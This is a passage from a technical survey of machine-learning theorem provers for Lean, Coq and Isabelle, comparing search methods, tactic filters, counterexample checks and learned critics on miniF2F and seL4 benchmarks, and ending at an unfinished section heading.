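The best Evariste model solved about eleven more of the 244 problems than GPT-f, but it had trained on the miniF2F validation statements, without their proofs, and GPT-f had not. The one-day and seven-day versions make a fairer comparison because they used the same 327 exercises as GPT-f. The one-day version solved about six more problems than GPT-f with roughly a ninth of the GPU time, measured in A100-days. That measure leaves out the CPUs that run Lean, and Evariste had 200 provers with 48 CPU cores each.

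GPT-f and Evariste both made 64 attempts per problem, but Evariste could sample far more tactics in each attempt. GPT-f could sample at most 262,144 tactics per problem. According to Lample and colleagues, Evariste allowed 5,000 expansions per attempt and drew 8, 16, 32 or 48 tactics per expansion. At the average of 26, its maximum over 64 attempts is about 8.3 million tactics, or about 32 times GPT-f's. Evariste also changed its search settings on every attempt, which may have helped it find proofs that repeated runs with one setting would miss.

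The models and training data differed too. Evariste had about 600 million parameters and GPT-f had 774 million, and their pretraining was different. Evariste also learned from synthetic theorems translated from Equations into Lean. Without them, its score falls from 41.0% to 38.5%, so these theorems account for more than half of its 4.4-point lead over GPT-f.

On Metamath, Evariste proved 65.4% of validation theorems with 32 attempts before any online training, compared with 56.5% for GPT-f after retraining. Lample and colleagues attribute the result to "HTPS alone", but the provers used different models and different theorems. Rute (2022), in *Paper*, a discussion with Lean users, noted that GPT-f's validation theorems were a random sample, whereas Evariste's included only theorems that no other proof used. These might be easier, because they exclude lemmas that contain the hard parts of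 proofs, or harder, because they may be newer. A member of the Evariste team replied that early experiments had shown no difference between the two kinds of split, though the team had not checked again at the end.

Online training then raised the share of Metamath test theorems that Evariste proved from 61.2% to 72.4%, again with 32 attempts. This is better evidence for online training than the comparison with GPT-f, because both versions of Evariste were tested on the same theorems.

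The gain from selecting whole trees remains unknown because Evariste's model has not been run with best-first search and the same tactic budget. Outside researchers would have had trouble running this experiment with the original code. *Open HTPS*, a later reimplementation in C++, reports that the part available to them did not work.

Meta AI announced in 2022 that its prover had solved ten International Mathematical Olympiad problems, five times as many as any earlier AI system. One of the Olympiad proofs that Lample and colleagues print depends on a mistake in the formal statement. The problem, from 2001, contains the expression b + d − a + c. The benchmark states it for natural numbers, where subtraction stops at zero, so Lean evaluates the expression as c if a is larger than b + d. Lample and colleagues note that this made the problem easier and that the proof fails on the corrected statement.

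## 3D-Prover and the seL4 prover: filtering tactics and subgoals before the search goes on

HTPS selects goals carefully, but it runs the tactics its model samples without first checking whether they are worth running. *3D-Prover* (Lamont, Norrish and colleagues, 2024) recorded the results of tactics from ReProver, the Lean prover described earlier, on miniF2F problems. About 75% of the tactics produced an error, and many others led to a state that another tactic had already reached.

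3D-Prover filters tactics before Lean runs them, so it must predict what each tactic will do from only the goal and the tactic's text. A prover built for seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, filters the states that remain after Isabelle has run the tactics. It can test the actual subgoals, but only after spending time running the tactics.

### Errors, repeats and progress

In *Understanding and Improving Automated Proof Synthesis for Interactive Theorem Provers*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) sort sampled tactics by outcome. In their example, a model for Coq proposes `apply h`, `simpl` and `auto`. Coq rejects `apply h`, accepts `simpl` without any change to the proof state, and accepts `auto`, which moves the proof forward.

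In search logs from four Coq provers, failed proofs involved many more attempted tactics than successful ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to models that give high probabilities to errors and repeats, and so rank useful tactics low. A prover therefore can't avoid these wasted attempts just by keeping the most probable tactics.

Sampling more tactics also has diminishing returns. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *CARTS* that near-duplicates become a bigger problem as a prover tries more tactics per state. The same pattern appears in the 3D-Prover experiments, where 84% of ReProver's 8 most probable tactics for a goal produced a distinct response from Lean, but only 71% of the top 32 did. Distinct responses include both new subgoals and new error messages.

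### Predicting what a tactic will do

Lamont and colleagues trained a model to predict Lean's response to a tactic, so that they could filter tactics before running them. They collected 498,236 examples from one ReProver run on the 244 validation problems of miniF2F. Each example contains a goal, a tactic, the time Lean took, and either the resulting subgoals or the error message.

The model has three parts:

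1. An encoder reads the goal and the tactic together and produces a vector of 1,472 numbers, scaled to length 1.
2. A small predictor uses the vector to estimate whether the tactic will run and how long it will take.
3. A decoder reads the vector and the goal, and writes the subgoals or error message it expects from Lean.

The decoder never receives the tactic's text, so it can predict the response well only if the vector contains information about the tactic's effect. Training therefore pushes tactics with similar effects towards similar vectors. Similar wording is a poor sign of similar effects, since a statement and its negation can differ by a single character.

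Lamont and colleagues held back 5% of the examples for testing. The table shows the F1 score for predicting whether a tactic runs. It also shows how often one of four predicted responses matched Lean's exactly.

| What the model receives | F1 score | Exact response in four guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 0.22 | 13% |
| Goal and tactic, with the tactic encoded separately | 0.76 | 27% |
| Goal and tactic, encoded together | 0.88 | 32% |

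F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of tactics predicted to run that do run) and recall (the share of working tactics that are predicted to run). The best version correctly classified 85% of the working tactics and 97% of the failing ones. Some test goals also occur in training with other tactics, which could make the task too easy. But the version that receives only the goal has the same advantage and does badly, so most of the accuracy must come from the tactic.

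### Choosing tactics that are good and different

For each goal, ReProver generates 64 candidate tactics, and 3D-Prover passes 8, 16 or 32 of them to Lean. It selects them with a determinantal point process, a way of drawing random subsets that favours good items that are unlike each other. It would keep many near-duplicates if it took the most probable tactics, and many poor ones if it chose at random.

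Each tactic $i$ has a quality $q_i$ and the vector from the encoder. The similarity $S_{ij}$ of two tactics is the dot product of their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. The probability of keeping a subset $A$ of the chosen size is

$$P(A) \propto \Big(\prod_{i \in A} q_i^2\Big)\,\det(S_A),$$

where $S_A$ is the table of similarities among the tactics in $A$. For two tactics, the determinant is $1 - S_{12}^2$. It is 0 if their vectors are identical, so the rule never keeps both, and 1 if they are perpendicular.

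Suppose a goal has three candidates with qualities 1, 0.9 and 0.6, and the prover may run two. The first two are near-duplicates with a similarity of 0.95. The third has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them.

| Pair kept | Product of squared qualities | Determinant | Product of the two | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.81 | 0.0975 | 0.079 | 11% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.356 | 49% |
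| 2 and 3 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.289 | 40% |

The determinantal rule keeps tactic 3 in 89% of draws, despite its low quality, because no other tactic on the list resembles it. In the other 11% it chooses tactics 1 and 2, the pair that a filter keeping the two best tactics would always choose.

Lamont and colleagues illustrate the rule with a goal for which ReProver generated several tactics, including `subst c`, `rw h₁`, `simp [h₁]` and `symmetry`. ReProver scored `simp [h₁]` higher than `symmetry`. But once `subst c` and `rw h₁` are in the subset, the rule favours `symmetry`, because the predicted effect of `simp [h₁]` is closer to the predicted effects of the two tactics already chosen.

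The quality score can combine three quantities:

$$q_i = m_i + \lambda_s s_i + \lambda_\tau \tau_i.$$

Here $m_i$ is ReProver's score for the tactic, normalised over the 64 candidates. The term $s_i$ is the predicted probability that the tactic runs, and $\tau_i$ is higher for tactics expected to run faster. The weights $\lambda_s$ and $\lambda_\tau$ were both 0 in the main experiments, so quality was just ReProver's score, and the new model affected the choice only through the similarities.

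### A few more proofs from the same number of tactics

Every version used best-first search, ranked goals by cumulative log-probability, and had a 600-second limit per attempt. The versions differed only in how they chose tactics from ReProver's 64 candidates. The table shows the percentage of miniF2F problems solved with one attempt. The test results for random choice and 3D-Prover are averages over four runs.

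| Tactics kept per goal | Test: most probable | Test: random | Test: 3D-Prover | Validation: most probable | Validation: 3D-Prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 22.4 | 19.0 | 24.4 | 21.7 | 25.0 |
| 16 | 26.5 | 25.4 | 27.3 | 26.6 | 29.1 |
| 32 | 27.8 | 27.4 | 28.2 | 27.9 | 28.7 |

On the test set, 3D-Prover solved about five more problems than the most-probable rule when each kept 8 tactics, and about one more when each kept 32. The gains on the validation set are larger, but the predictor had trained on attempts at those same problems, so the test results are the fairer measure.

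Stricter filtering makes the choice of tactics matter more, but fewer problems get solved. With 8 tactics per goal, 3D-Prover solved 24.4% of the test problems, while the simplest rule solved 27.8% with 32. Most proofs ReProver finds are short, so trying many tactics near the start helps more than searching deeply.

Repeated attempts further reduce 3D-Prover's advantage over random choice. After four attempts with 32 tactics per goal, both had solved 29.8%. With 8 tactics, 3D-Prover had solved 28.6% and random choice 25.7%. The most-probable rule gains nothing from repetition here, because the method that generated the 64 candidates always returns the same list.

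Lamont and colleagues expect better search to add much less than a better model. They point to DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, where tree search raised the number of proofs by a relative 2–4% and improvements to the model raised it by about 36%. A filter has the advantage that it can also work with newer models. The NeurIPS 2025 version of *3D-Prover* extends the experiments to LeanDojo's benchmark and several open models, and reports more proofs there too.

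### Fewer errors did not mean more proofs

To test whether predicting a tactic's effect was necessary, Lamont and colleagues replaced the encoder with one of the same size that had learned only to reproduce the tactic's text, so its vectors reflect wording. With 8 tactics per goal, 3D-Prover solved 23.0% of the validation problems using this encoder and 25.0% using the normal one. The figures were 27.9% and 29.1% with 16 tactics, and 27.0% and 28.7% with 32. The differences are three to five problems in single runs, but the normal encoder did better each time.

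A test on a whole-proof generator also suggests that varied wording is not enough. Burton, in *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, drew proofs from a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 and solved 42 miniF2F problems with 32 samples each. Doubling the samples to 64 solved no others. Paraphrasing the prompt did not help either, but cycling through 15 fixed tactic skeletons solved about 12 more problems on average than the baseline with 16 samples.

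The remaining 3D-Prover experiments changed the weights in the quality score. The starting setting in the table weights predicted success and speed at 0.1 each, and each later row changes one thing. The middle column shows the direct effect with 8 tactics per goal.

| Setting | Direct effect | Solved, 8 tactics | Solved, 16 | Solved, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting setting | | 25.0% | 28.7% | 28.3% |
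| Weight on predicted success raised to 0.5 | tactics that run: 43.3% to 56.5% | 25.8% | 27.9% | 28.7% |
| Weight on predicted speed raised to 1 | average running time: 155 to 136 ms | 22.5% | 27.0% | 27.9% |
| ReProver's scores flattened to increase variety | distinct responses: 90.8% to 91.7% | 23.8% | 26.6% | 27.0% |

Each change did what it was meant to do, but none clearly led to more proofs. The result for predicted success is the most surprising, because the share of tactics that ran rose by 13 percentage points while the number of problems solved changed by +2, −2 and +1. Lamont and colleagues suspect that the filter discarded useful tactics that the predictor had wrongly marked as failures. Easy tactics may also be part of the reason, since a step that slightly simplifies an expression nearly always runs but seldom finishes a proof.

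The best single combination of settings and subset size solved 29.1% of the validation problems, while all 15 together solved 32.8%, so different settings suit different problems.

### Refuting subgoals in the seL4 prover

A predictor can only guess whether a tactic will run, but once the tactic has run, a program can try to show that the resulting subgoals are unprovable. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in Isabelle for theorems from the seL4 kernel. The kernel's original proof took about 20 person-years and contains more than 100,000 lines.

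Their prover uses a small language model, either Qwen3-1.7B or Mistral-7B, which they fine-tuned on 181,887 pairs of a proof state and the next step in a human proof. The model proposes 128 steps for each state the search expands. Isabelle runs them, and two tools then test the resulting states for counterexamples:

- QuickCheck tries random values in the parts of a statement that Isabelle can execute.
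- Nitpick translates the statement into a problem about small finite structures and has a SAT solver, a program for Boolean logic, look for one in which the statement is false.

This offers a way to remove the unprovable subgoal n + k < m + k, which `apply le_of_lt` left in the first section. Setting all three numbers to 0 satisfies the hypothesis n ≤ m but turns the subgoal into 0 < 0, so QuickCheck refutes it if it tries those values.

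The tools can't help with a goal that is true but too hard for the prover. They may also miss a false goal if its only counterexamples are large or the statement involves definitions that Isabelle can't execute.

### Detecting equivalent states

The provers described so far mostly recognise duplicate goals by comparing their text. But two states with different text can still pose the same problem, for example if only their variable names differ. The seL4 prover by He and colleagues checks for such duplicates with SolveDirect, an Isabelle tool that tests whether an existing theorem immediately proves a new one. The prover treats both states as theorems and keeps only one if each follows directly from the other.

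The implication must be direct because any two true theorems logically imply each other. If the test accepted long proofs of the implication, every provable goal would count as a duplicate of every other.

He and colleagues give the example of a seL4 theorem about signed overflow, which relates the sum of two machine words to the sum of the integers they represent. During the search, the model proposed 8,445 steps. (These are presumably only the steps that Isabelle accepted, since a rejected step leaves no state to test.)

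| Stage | States removed | States left |
|---|---|---|
| After running the steps | | 8,445 |
| Duplicates, 44.2% | about 3,730 | about 4,710 |
| Counterexamples, 52.3% of the rest | about 2,460 | about 2,250 |

Only about 27% of the states remain. But this theorem is far from typical. Over the whole evaluation, the tools found an average of 1.3 counterexamples per theorem, and an average of 11.1 in the searches that found any, so only about one search in eight found a counterexample. Statements about machine arithmetic are easy to test with concrete numbers, but much of seL4 concerns properties of an entire kernel state, which are harder to test.

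### Ranking the states that are left

The prover ranks the remaining states by the model's log-probabilities, as GPT-f first did, but adjusts for the length of the path. If steps $a_0, \dots, a_{L-1}$ lead from the theorem through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots$ to $s_L$, the score is

$$\text{score}(s_L) = \frac{1}{L^{\alpha}} \sum_{t=0}^{L-1} \log p(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The exponent $\alpha$ controls the adjustment. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives GPT-f's cumulative log-probability. He and colleagues use $\alpha = 1$, which gives the average log-probability per step. The search then expands up to five of the highest-scoring states together.

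In the earlier example, GPT-f ranked a goal reached through one tactic with a probability of 0.2 above a goal reached through three tactics with a probability of 0.5 each. Their average log-probabilities per tactic are −1.61 and −0.69, so the seL4 prover expands the deeper goal first.

An average can also rise as a path gets longer. If the next step from the deeper goal has a probability of 0.9, the average rises from −0.69 to −0.55, even if that step achieves nothing. Duplicate detection therefore matters more than under GPT-f's rule, because without it a search could repeat a loop of very probable steps and improve its score each time.

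When Isabelle rejects a step, the prover tries to repair it by combining the step's lemmas with the 12 most common tactics, or by replacing a nonexistent lemma with ones whose names are spelled similarly. In the published algorithm, a repaired step keeps the log-probability of the original, so the search ranks the new state by how likely the model was to generate the rejected step rather than the repaired one.

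Like GPT-f's first score, this one does not account for whether a state looks provable. This weakness matters more in longer proofs, where log-probabilities are unreliable according to *InternLM2.5-StepProver* (2024). That paper's trained critic is one of the alternatives covered next.

If the search fails, the prover runs Sledgehammer on the 16 highest-scoring states, with a 60-second limit for its solvers. Calling it at every step, as Thor's model could, would have taken too long.

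### What the seL4 prover proved

He et al. tested the prover on three sets of seL4 theorems, including one from parts of the project not used in training. Selene and FVEL are earlier systems in which a language model writes whole proofs.

| Prover | Theorems proved | Share of human proof lines covered |
|---|---|---|
| Selene, using GPT-4o | 5.6% | 1.1% |
| FVEL | 7.8% | 1.6% |
| Sledgehammer alone | 40.3% | 15.0% |
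| seL4 prover with Qwen3-1.7B | 70.4% | not reported |
| seL4 prover with Mistral-7B | 77.6% | 36.2% |

The last column counts the lines in the human proofs of the theorems each system proved. It shows that the prover mostly succeeds on theorems with short proofs. The prover proved about 20% of the 393 theorems whose human proofs exceed 10 lines. It proved 69.8% of the theorems in the parts of seL4 that were absent from training.

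The paper gives all methods a limit of 120 minutes, but about a fifth of the seL4 prover's successful proofs took longer. Leaving those out would reduce its success rate to about 63%, still far above Sledgehammer's 40.3%.

Training the model on seL4 made the largest difference. With tree search but no Sledgehammer, Mistral-7B proved none of the theorems before fine-tuning and 59.8% afterwards. He and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3.2, without fine-tuning, on a random sample of 200 theorems, adding one component at a time. It proved 5.5% by itself, 12.5% with tree search, then 33.0% with retrieval of similar steps and lemmas also added, and 52.0% with Sledgehammer added as well. The fine-tuned model with tree search and Sledgehammer proved 70.0%.

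Step repair helped with theorems for which the model proposed few usable steps. With repair, the prover proved 24.7% of the 77 theorems where every initial proposal had failed.

Counterexample detection did not directly increase the success rate. That is unsurprising if only about one search in eight contains a counterexample, and those searches may have had enough budget to succeed anyway. Because He and colleagues report no proof rate without duplicate detection, its effect on the results is unknown. In the overflow example, duplicate detection removed more states than the counterexample tools did.

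### Can a filter discard the only route to a proof?

3D-Prover can discard the only tactic that leads to a proof, because it chooses the subset once for each goal and the tactics it leaves out don't come back later in the same search. In the three-tactic example, suppose only tactic 2 leads to a proof. Keeping the two most probable tactics would always include it, while the determinantal rule includes it only 51% of the time. If only tactic 3 works, keeping the two most probable tactics would never include it, while the determinantal rule includes it 89% of the time.

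Because the filter is random, a useful tactic that it drops in one attempt may be kept in another. If the search reaches that goal in each of four attempts, the probability that tactic 2 is kept at least once is about 94%. A deterministic filter that drops the tactic once will drop it in every attempt.

Putting weight on predicted success can lead 3D-Prover to filter out useful tactics, because the model fails to recognise 15% of working tactics. Long or unusual tactics might be especially likely to get low estimates, and a hard problem may need one of them. With no weight on predicted success, 3D-Prover can use part of its budget on tactics that fail in different ways, because its vectors also encode error messages.

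Reordering the candidates is safer than discarding them. Zhang and colleagues mined human Coq proofs for common sequences of tactics, then moved candidates that continued such a sequence up the list. This proved 8.05% more theorems on average than existing tools. A useful tactic that breaks the usual pattern stays on the list, although the search may run out of time before trying it.

Discarding a subgoal because of a genuine counterexample, on the other hand, can't remove a route to a proof, because no sequence of tactics will prove a subgoal that is false for values satisfying its hypotheses. Duplicate detection is nearly as safe, since the search keeps an equivalent state, but it can still delay a proof. If the search first reaches a state through improbable steps and later finds a better-scoring path to it, the published algorithm skips the second copy and leaves the first where it was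 in the queue. DeepHOL avoids losing the connection to the second path by sharing goals between branches.

### Are the counterexamples genuine?

QuickCheck's simplest counterexamples are easy to verify, because Isabelle can substitute the values and calculate the result. Others are less certain. Nitpick approximates infinite sets, such as the natural numbers, with finite ones, so a counterexample may result from the approximation. Isabelle labels these counterexamples as potentially spurious. The rule He and colleagues describe discards any state with a counterexample, so a spurious one could make the search miss a proof.

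A tool that searches for counterexamples can wrongly reject a goal with an unfilled hole if it treats the hole as an arbitrary number. Given the goals 2 ≤ ?z and ?z ≤ 5 from the first section, it would refute 2 ≤ ?z with ?z = 0, although the prover could still choose ?z = 3 and prove both.

Even a genuine counterexample shows only that one state is unprovable. Among the 241 validation theorems that the seL4 prover failed to prove, 23 had at least one state with a counterexample. He and colleagues blame the benchmark, suggesting that a necessary assumption was lost when these theorems were extracted from seL4. That could be right when the counterexample refutes the original theorem. But a counterexample to a later state may mean only that the model chose a bad step, as `apply le_of_lt` shows, so some of the 23 could still be provable.

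### What filtering costs

Running 3D-Prover's encoder on all 64 candidates roughly doubled the time needed to generate tactics, while drawing the subset took almost no time. Lamont and colleagues had too little memory to encode the candidates in one batch, so better hardware would reduce this time. Encoding each tactic without its goal would also take less computation, but it lowered the F1 score from 0.88 to 0.76.

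Running fewer tactics saves some of this time. At about 0.2 seconds per tactic, running 8 instead of 64 saves around 11 seconds per goal if Lean runs them one after another. But keeping the 8 most probable tactics saves just as much without an encoder, so the encoder is worth the extra computation only if it chooses better tactics.

The seL4 prover has to run every step in Isabelle before it can filter the result, and the counterexample and duplicate tests then take more time. Isabelle can be slow on a project of this size. In one part of seL4, a single step took more than a minute to process until He and colleagues added a cache. They don't give separate timings for the filters. Successful proofs took 139 minutes on average, but a few very slow ones raise that figure, and 58.4% took less than 10 minutes.

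Filtering states also doesn't prevent tactics from failing outright. On the 241 validation theorems it failed to prove, the prover attempted 7.77 million steps, about 32,000 per theorem, and Isabelle rejected 69.8% of those steps. Sixty percent of the errors came from citing a fact that did not exist in the current context. A prover could catch those errors by looking up the name before running the step, without a neural network to predict the outcome.

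## InternLM2.5-StepProver, HunyuanProver and LeanProgress: models trained to rank proof states

The seL4 prover ranks the states that pass its filters by log-probability, which doesn't measure how close a state is to a proof. GPT-f's outcome and proof-size objectives were early attempts to predict that. From 2024, several groups tried again with larger models and other training targets. A critic can learn to predict which of two states is better, whether a state lies on a proof, or how many steps remain.

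### Labels from a finished search

The labels for all three targets come from searches that have found a proof. Suppose a search has proved n + k ≤ m + k with the four tactics from the first section, and has also stored two states that the proof doesn't use. `apply le_of_lt` led to the unprovable n + k < m + k, and `rw add_comm n k` led to k + n ≤ m + k, which is true but no easier than the original goal.

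| State | On the proof? | Steps remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Original goal | +1 | 4 |
| Both induction goals | +1 | 3 |
| Step case alone | +1 | 2 |
| Step case after rewriting | +1 | 1 |
| n + k < m + k | −1 | no label |
| k + n ≤ m + k | −1 | no label |

The −1 for k + n ≤ m + k is a false negative, like some of GPT-f's labels, because the state has a proof that the search didn't reach. A second problem, which Yang and colleagues point out in *CARTS*, is that states off the proof can far outnumber those on it, so a model can fit the labels fairly well by giving almost every state a low score.

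Training on step counts avoids false negatives because it leaves out unproved states. But the training data then contains no dead ends, and the counts may be too high if the search missed a shorter proof.

A pair is a weaker claim, because it only ranks the two induction goals above k + n ≤ m + k. That ranking is reasonable even though both states are provable. It can still be wrong, for instance if the rejected state had a shorter proof. Yang and colleagues reduce this risk by using a text encoder to discard pairs whose resulting states are too similar.

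To learn from pairs, a critic gives each state $s$ a number $V(s)$. The Bradley–Terry model, which Yang and colleagues use to compare two tactics for the same state, turns a difference between two such numbers into a probability. Applied to a better state $s^+$ and a worse one $s^-$, the model and its training loss are

$$P(s^+ \succ s^-) = \frac{e^{V(s^+)}}{e^{V(s^+)} + e^{V(s^-)}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log P(s^+ \succ s^-).$$

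If the better state scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities or the loss, so a score of 1.5 has no meaning by itself. The scores can still order a queue, but HTPS couldn't multiply them across subgoals as it multiplies probabilities.

### One queue in three orders

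Earlier in the same search, after it has run `induction k` and closed the base case, three states are waiting in the queue. The scores below are invented, and the numbers in brackets give each state's place in the queue.

| State | Log-probability | Pairwise critic | Predicted steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| n + k < m + k | −1.20 (1) | −0.9 (3) | 1 (1) |
| k + n ≤ m + k | −1.39 (2) | −0.2 (2) | 4 (3) |
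| Step case alone | −1.43 (3) | 1.5 (1) | 2 (2) |

Log-probability ranks the step case last because reaching it took two tactics, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 (a product of 0.24), while the other states took one tactic each, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.25. The pairwise critic correctly ranks the step case first. The step predictor correctly moves the step case ahead of k + n ≤ m + k, but it also predicts that the unprovable inequality can be proved in one step. This is a plausible mistake for a model trained only on states with proofs, many of them short inequalities.

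### InternLM2.5-StepProver: learning from pairs

*InternLM2.5-StepProver* combines a policy with 7 billion parameters and a critic with 1.8 billion. The critic learns from two sorts of pairs:

- A path pair contains two states from the same proof, and the later one is better.
- A sibling pair contains a state on the proof and another state reached from the same parent, and the one on the proof is better.

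The critic learns to recognise progress from path pairs, and steps that don't lead towards a proof from sibling pairs. The training data contained about 454,000 pairs. The critic ordered 78.0% of pairs correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In an example on InternLM's page for the released model, the task is to identify which state is closer to "no goals", the message Lean displays when a proof is complete.

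During the search, the policy still generates the tactics, but the critic's score replaces log-probability in choosing which state to expand next. The critic scores each state separately, so a queue of 1,000 states takes 1,000 evaluations, whereas comparing every pair would take about half a million.

With 256 attempts per problem, best-first search that ranked proof states by log-probability solved 59.4% of the miniF2F test problems. When the critic guided half of the attempts, the result rose to 65.9%, about 16 more problems. *InternLM2.5-StepProver* attributes the whole increase to the critic in the abstract of its revised version.

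This is good evidence that search guided by the critic finds proofs that search guided by log-probability misses. It's weaker evidence that the critic ranks states better, because no run used the critic for all 256 attempts. Some of the gain may come from using two different search orders, since an attempt guided by a mediocre critic could be more useful than a 200th attempt with a method that has failed 199 times.

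Proofs found with the critic averaged 4.44 tactics, compared with 1.66 for best-first search. This is consistent with the bias of cumulative log-probability towards shallow states. But longer proofs aren't inherently better, and some of the extra tactics may be unnecessary.

### HunyuanProver: three critics for one policy

In *HunyuanProver*, Li, Du and colleagues (2024) compared several critics on a 7-billion-parameter Lean prover built at Tencent. They had translated millions of ordinary mathematics problems into Lean and put the prover through more than ten rounds of searching for proofs and retraining.

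Their baseline is policy confidence, the average log-probability per token of a tactic:

$$f(c) = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{j=1}^{|c|} \log p(c_j \mid q, n, c_1, \dots, c_{j-1}),$$

where $c$ is the tactic, $|c|$ its length in tokens, $n$ the state and $q$ the theorem. Averaging removes the penalty for long tactics. As defined, the score also covers only one tactic, whereas GPT-f adds up the whole path.

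The process reward model predicts whether a state leads to a proof. A state is labelled +1 if it can reach a finished proof in the search tree and −1 if not, and training minimises the squared error. The best prediction for a state with probability $p$ of success is therefore $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, so a score of 0.2 corresponds to a 60% chance of success. This target is the most exposed to false negatives, which are provable states labelled −1 because the search didn't find a proof.

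The distance critic predicts the number of steps left in the proof. Exact numbers are hard to learn because each large distance appears in few training states. The critic therefore predicts the number from coarse to fine, following a path down a binary tree that halves the range at each level. With a range of 1 to 8, it predicts 6 as (2, 3, 6), meaning the second half of the range, then the third quarter, then 6 itself. The full system covers distances up to 64 and treats anything larger as 64.

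The search compares two states by comparing these paths from left to right, so (2, 3, 5) comes ahead of (2, 3, 6). For consistent paths, this gives the same order as comparing the final numbers directly, so the tree helps with learning the distances but doesn't change how the search uses them. Li and colleagues argue that nearby numbers share the start of their paths, which is true of 5 and 6 but not of 4 and 5, whose paths are (1, 2, 4) and (2, 3, 5). A model unsure between 4 and 5 therefore has to choose between them in its first prediction.

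Li and colleagues tested the critics on three versions of the prover. The table shows how many of the 244 miniF2F test problems each combination solved.

| Search and critic | Version 12 | Version 14 | Version 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-first, policy confidence | 149 (61.1%) | 153 (62.7%) | 158 (64.8%) |
| Best-first, distance critic | not tested | 160 (65.6%) | 167 (68.4%) |
| Tree search, process reward model | 152 (62.3%) | 162 (66.4%) | not tested |

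The distance critic gives the cleaner comparison because only the score changes. Using it instead of policy confidence solved 7 more problems with version 14 and 9 more with version 16. Under policy confidence, moving from version 12 to version 16 also added 9 problems, so the critic helped about as much as four more rounds of training.

The process reward model ran only with Monte Carlo tree search. Best-first search samples 8 tactics for a state and never returns to it. Tree search can return to a state, and it gives the state a larger budget if the critic's scores for its descendants differ greatly from the state's own. It also favors rarely visited states with a bonus. The 3 and 9 additional problems could therefore come from the critic, from returning to important states, or from both. Li and colleagues left separating these effects to future work. With version 14, the process reward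 model with tree search beat the distance critic by only two problems, too few to show which is better.

The final system allowed 600 attempts with 400 expansions each and 8 tactics per expansion, or up to 1.92 million tactics per problem. The paper's description of the set-up allows 800 expansions, which would double that figure. InternLM2.5-StepProver scored 65.9% with up to 4.9 million tactics per problem. But the two systems use different policies, so HunyuanProver's higher score doesn't show that distances are a better training target than pairs.

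Search guided by the distance critic found more deep proofs than search guided by policy confidence. It also found longer proofs for some of the easiest theorems, even though the critic is meant to favor the states closest to a finished proof. Li and colleagues note that any error in the critic directly affects a best-first search that has no other guide. *MPS-Prover* (2025), a later step prover, adds heuristic scoring rules to its learned critic partly to counter such bias. The next section covers a prover whose developers argue that a well-trained policy needs no separate critic.

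### LeanProgress: predicting the steps that remain

In *LeanProgress*, George, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to predict how many steps remain in a proof, for use with ReProver, the retrieval-based Lean prover described earlier. They ran ReProver on theorems from Mathlib and Lean Workbook Plus, a collection of problems translated into Lean. When a search found several proofs of a theorem, they kept the shortest. Each state in that proof became a training example, labelled with the number of steps left. These labels are better than those from the first proof found, but they still depend on which proofs ReProver can find.

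Most of these proofs were very short, with an average length of 2.47 steps. A model trained on them could do well by always predicting one or two. George and colleagues therefore sampled the data at different rates:

| Length of the proof | Share of examples kept |
|---|---|
| 1–5 steps | 1% |
| 6–10 steps | 30% |
| 11–15 steps | 50% |
| 16–20 steps | 70% |
| 21 steps or more | 100% |

The average length rose to 10.1. LeanProgress then fine-tuned DeepSeek Coder, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that runs on a personal computer. All the states of a theorem were kept in the same data split so that no test theorem appeared in training.

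The model predicted the exact number of steps for 62.5% of test states when it read only the state, and for 75.8% when it also read the tactics used so far. Adding the tactics also reduced the average error from 5.08 steps to 3.15. George and colleagues suggest that the earlier tactics reveal the strategy of the proof. Since about three-quarters of the predictions are exact, the wrong ones miss by about 13 steps on average, and by about 23 for proofs of 21 steps or more. Errors this large can move a state a long way up or down the queue.

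These figures also describe only states from successful proofs. The queue in a real proof search also contains dead ends, which have no correct number of remaining steps. GPT-f's proof-size objective had a bucket for unproved states, but LeanProgress has no equivalent.

To rank a state, LeanProgress combines the prediction $\hat{n}(s)$ with the log-probability score $P(s)$:

$$C(s) = \alpha\left(-\frac{2\,\hat{n}(s)}{N_{\max}}\right) + (1-\alpha)\,P(s),$$

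where $N_{\max}$ is the largest number of steps for any state in the proof and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the prediction. Take the invented queue again, with $N_{\max} = 4$ and $\alpha = 0.2$. The unprovable inequality scores −1.06, the step case −1.34 and k + n ≤ m + k −1.51. The step case moves up one place, but the dead end stays in front because both parts of the formula favour it.

George and colleagues tested the formula on Mathlib theorems with a limit of two minutes each. The results are averages over three runs.

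| Weight on predicted steps | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| 0 (log-probability only) | 41.4% |
| 0.2 | 45.2% |
| 0.5 | 44.5% |
| 1 (predicted steps only) | 18.5% |

LeanProgress's prediction added 3.8 points when combined with log-probability, well above the variation between runs of about 0.7. Used alone, it did far worse than log-probability, probably because its training data lacked dead ends. The policy's probabilities help to lower the priority of implausible steps, and without them nothing stops the search from pursuing a state that only appears close to a finished proof. HunyuanProver's distance critic worked without log-probability in the score, so predicted distances can work alone. The two experiments differ in the policy, the critic's training and the test theorems, and neither paper explains why the results differ.

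More accurate predictions helped the search prove slightly more theorems. Replacing DeepSeek Coder with Qwen 2.5 Coder raised prediction accuracy from 75.8% to 79.4% and the share of theorems proved from 45.2% to 46.4%. Search guided by the predictions also needed fewer samples. With 8 tactics per state, it proved 42.9% of the theorems, more than search guided by log-probability alone proved with 32.

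A predicted number of remaining steps is easier for a person to interpret than a pairwise score. George and colleagues added a tactic to Lean Copilot that displays this number beside the suggested tactics.

### Ranking failed proofs for repair

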